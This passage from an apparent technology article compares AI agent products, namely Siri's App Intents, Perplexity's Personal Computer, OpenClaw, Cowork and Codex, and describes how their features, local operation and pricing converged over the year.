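**Siri AI** has an advantage none of the others can match, because Apple makes the operating system. App developers can offer Siri specific actions, such as creating a note or starting a timer, through a system called App Intents, so Siri doesn't need to find a button on the screen. As with scripting, Siri can't use an action the developer hasn't offered. It suits short requests within apps that support it. An agent that can browse, write code and create files is better for a job such as researching five competitors and emailing the slides.

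### How the differences have narrowed since May

In February, Fortune's Goldman called Computer "an OpenClaw for everyone else", except that it kept the work in the cloud. That difference had narrowed by May, since Personal Computer could access the user's files too.

The local-first mode that Hall covered in October removed most of OpenClaw's remaining advantage, because running everything on one's own machine had been one of the best reasons to choose it. That reason still holds for people whose Macs have too little memory for Perplexity's local models, because OpenClaw lets them pick a smaller model or run the agent on another machine.

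The price gap has also narrowed, because Perplexity opened the Mac agent to Pro subscribers, which lowered its entry price to that of Cowork and Codex. Pricing still differs for heavy users, because Perplexity sells them more credits, while those on a flat subscription have to wait for their limit to reset or move up a plan.

Rivals have also become more like Perplexity's product. Personal Computer's control of Mac apps looks less distinctive than it did in May, now that GPT-6 Astra can operate a computer well. Perplexity's clearest remaining advantage over Cowork and Codex is that it offers models from several companies. That mattered in November, when Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch's tasks even though the two roughly tied on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Users who can switch between the two may get a much better result on a particular job, if they know which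 one to pick.
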